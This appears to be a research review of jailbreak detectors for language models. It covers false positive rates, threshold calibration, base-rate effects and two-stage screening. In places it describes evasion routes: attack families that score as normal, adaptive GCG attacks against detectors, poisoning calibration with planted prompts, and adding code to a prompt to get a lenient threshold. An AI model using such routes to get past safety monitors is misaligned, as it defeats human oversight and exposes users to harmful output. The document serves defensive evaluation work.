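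*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure for a detector that compares the text of AI agents' replies. Its threshold flagged none of 192 calibration replies for either of two models, which puts the false positive rate on such replies below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. On legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

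### What recalibration cost

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, separate from the 500 test prompts. This brought the FPR close to 5% but lowered detection. The table shows the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families:

| Detector | FPR, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
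|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Recalibration moves the threshold without changing the score, so MTK could not have achieved its 96.5% at a 5% FPR on these users' prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had reported that MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 at a 5% FPR, with Dolly prompts as the normal inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues came close to this with their Dolly threshold, which caught 39 of 42 attacks (93%) from a version of GCG, while the ToxicChat threshold caught 18 (43%).

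A 5% FPR is still high for a chat service. At a target of 1%, no detector averaged more than 41.6%:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity | 0.52–0.60 | 9–17% | 12–25% |
| MTK | 0.91–0.96 | 13–37% | 55–74% |
| Linear probe | 0.88–0.95 | 19–42% | 40–71% |
| GradSafe | 0.79–0.95 | 18–22% | 35–70% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.59–0.93 | 1–27% | 9–53% |

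Each range covers the four language models. The FPRs are targets, and at the 1% target the realized FPRs were between 0.4% and 2.0%.

### High AUROC with almost no detection

The averages include some near-total failures. One attack family, SAA, wraps a harmful request in a fixed template and adds a suffix. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% setting.

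An AUROC of 0.918 does not rule this out. If a detector catches a share d of attacks at an FPR of f, then the area above the ROC curve is at least f(1 − d). Rearranging gives

d ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

At an FPR of 5%, the AUROC must therefore exceed 0.95 to guarantee any detection. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported an average AUROC of 0.9999 for its detector, which is high enough to imply an average detection rate of about 99% or more at a 1% FPR, though only for the attacks and normal inputs tested.

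The results for SAA on Llama-2 show how much detection depends on where the attacks' scores lie. Detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the realized FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. If all the attacks had the same score, higher than a share c of normal scores, the AUROC would be c, and detection would jump from zero to 100% when the FPR passed 1 − c. The measured AUROC was 0.942, which puts the jump at an FPR of 5.8%, between the two measured points. If normal and attack scores had instead followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, the detector would have caught about 73% of SAA at an FPR of 5.4%.

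Such a jump makes the detection rate very sensitive to sampling error. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Two operators drawing separate samples from the same users could land on opposite sides of the jump, one catching nearly all SAA attacks and the other nearly none. By the same reasoning, the jump on Llama-3 is at an FPR of 8.2%, too far from the target for sampling error to explain the failure.

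The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which alone could make their scores cluster. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore applied the template and suffixes to 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references among their nearest neighbours than ordinary, harmless prompts did.

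Perplexity's strengths are almost the opposite of MTK's. Its average AUROC was near chance, but at the 1% FPR setting it caught every SAA attack on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and 25% of those on Vicuna. Its detection rate for the other eleven attack families averaged 4% to 10%. An operator could combine the two detectors by giving perplexity a 1% FPR and MTK 4%, which would keep the total FPR at or below 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues call perplexity a useful complementary signal but did not test this combination.

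Changing the reference prompts can also improve detection of an attack that the detector misses, but it may worsen detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful references with SAA-style prompts and recalibrated, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

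MTK's results also depend on which reference prompts are drawn. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. The random seeds in MTK's published code ranked first or second of about 50 by average AUROC on every model, so the MTK figures above are probably better than a typical draw would give.

### The attackers did not adapt

All the attacks in the study were published prompts, and none was designed to avoid these detectors. The gaps therefore exist even when an attacker only copies published prompts.

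Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested informed attackers, using a version of GCG that also tried to evade the detector. On Llama-2, MTK caught 76% of these attacks, GradSafe 12% and HiddenDetect 4%. On Vicuna, MTK caught 85% and the other two caught none. However, the thresholds were set on Dolly prompts, and in the later study MTK's Dolly thresholds flagged about a quarter of ToxicChat prompts on these two models. We therefore don't know how many informed attacks MTK would catch at a threshold suited to real users. The attackers also had to optimize a substitute for the MTK score, because the score depends on ranks and has no usable gradient. Similar obstacles made PixelDefend look robust until stronger attacks got around them.

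The evaluation has other limits. An FPR of 1% on 500 test prompts is only five false alarms. Three attack families have fewer than 50 prompts each, yet count as much in the averages as those with 500. ToxicChat and WildChat may not resemble the traffic of a particular service, and the labels marking WildChat prompts as harmless came from software. The language models are small and several years old, and some detectors needed adapting to run on them. The detection rate counts attack prompts whether or not they worked. When the team read 40 completions that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

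### Forty-two hits among ten thousand alarms

Take the earlier example of a service with a million inputs a day, and let the 100 anomalous ones be jailbreaks. The best internal detector at the 1% setting, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks, so it would catch about 42 of them among some 10,000 false alarms. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

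where π is the share of attacks in the traffic, d the detection rate and f the FPR. Here it is 0.4%, or one alarm in about 240. The probe's measured FPR was lower than its target, at 0.4%, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms. But that figure comes from two flagged prompts out of 500, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 1.4%.

Raising the detection rate would help much less than lowering the FPR. At the same FPR, even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would produce 100 false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 41.6%, the FPR would have to be about 0.004%. Setting a threshold whose actual FPR is within about a tenth of that target would require some 2.4 million calibration prompts. The detector would also catch fewer attacks at that threshold.

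In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about detecting break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms would be real at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at an FPR of 1 in 1,000. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness, and that his example required a rate of 1 in 100,000.

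Axelsson chose this standard because a person has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. No one had run such experiments in computer security, so the exact share of false alarms that operators there would tolerate was a guess.

The result also depends heavily on π, whose value for jailbreaks is an assumption here. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to screen e-mails for phishing. Setting the threshold by rank instead of by the usual validation method cut the FPR from 4.0% to 0.8%, but also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of e-mails are phishing, the share of alarms that are real rises from 32% to 69%. If only 100 inputs in a million were attacks, about one in 90 alarms would be real with the rank-based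 threshold.

### Recalibrating on live traffic

Calibrating a threshold on recent prompts from the service itself addresses its failure to transfer from curated prompts to real ones. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, MTK thresholds set on ToxicChat for a 5% false positive rate produced rates of 3.2% to 5.4% on other ToxicChat prompts.

Calibrating on user prompts from another source may be accurate enough, though the actual refusal rate can be higher or lower than the target. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that Anthropic trained to block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team set thresholds for three versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and these versions refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic.

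A recalibrated threshold goes out of date when users change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of language models' tool calls, tested detectors whose scores became steadily noisier. Continual recalibration kept the rate of violations between 0.1% and 0.5%, about half the rate with fixed thresholds when noise was high. The paper suggests measuring how far the inputs have shifted and recalibrating only when the fixed threshold is about to exceed its limit, rather than after every small change.

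Live traffic also contains attacks. At 100 per million prompts, they would barely affect the threshold, but an attacker could raise it by planting extreme prompts. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% target, ten planted prompts would be enough. Bashari and colleagues propose having people check the highest-scoring calibration prompts. This is a partial defence, because anomalies remain if there are too many to check or if some score too low to be selected for checking.

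### Separate thresholds for types of input

A detector with an overall FPR of 1% can still flag most prompts of one kind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose each threshold using only short prompts. One linear probe flagged 1.0% of short harmless prompts, 13.6% of very long ones and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Another probe flagged 1.1% of the short prompts and 82.1% of the long ones. Both probes take a maximum over positions in the text, so longer inputs give them more chances of a false alarm, as with windowed perplexity.

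Giving each input type its own threshold can help considerably. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that first used one threshold for both text and images. With separate thresholds, its F1 score (F2 without the extra weight on detection) rose from 0.62 to 0.79 on text and from 0.68 to 0.98 on images for one underlying model. For another model, the text score did not change. Separate thresholds do not solve the transfer problem, however. One version of the full detector, required to keep its FPR at or below 0.1% on validation data, flagged 6% of harmless text in the test.

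Every additional type needs its own calibration data. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a minimum group size below which no threshold can satisfy the guarantee, which is 99 prompts for a 1% FPR. The chance that at least one threshold is badly wrong also grows with the number of types (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026). With 999 calibration prompts per type and a 1% target, a single threshold has a 7% chance of an FPR above 1.5%, and with ten types the chance that at least one threshold exceeds 1.5% is 51%.

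An attacker can also exploit separate thresholds for different kinds of prompts. If code gets a more lenient threshold because it often looks unusual, adding code to a jailbreak may be enough to have the whole prompt judged by that threshold.

### A second check on flagged prompts

The first detector can use a much lower threshold if flagged prompts go to a slower, more accurate check, as Jain and colleagues recommended for perplexity filters. On Llama-3, MTK caught 17% of attacks at the 1% setting and 74% at the 5% setting. At a 5% false positive rate, it would send about 50,000 harmless prompts and 74 attacks to the second check each day. If that check cleared 99.9% of the harmless prompts and confirmed 90% of the attacks, about 50 harmless prompts and 67 attacks would remain flagged.

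The 99.9% is optimistic, because different detectors often flag the same harmless prompts. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a detector, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. If the second check had an FPR of 14% on the prompts it receives, it would leave about 7,000 false alarms. It also cannot catch the 26 attacks that the first detector missed.

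The two detectors should therefore make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe on the model's hidden states and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Their final system uses a probe to screen all traffic and a separate classifier to help judge what the probe flags. In a month of production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

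People also tried to beat this system, and in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts they found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. But the system covers only one narrow group of subjects, and its developers trained it on examples of what to block. Kramár and colleagues reported that their own methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
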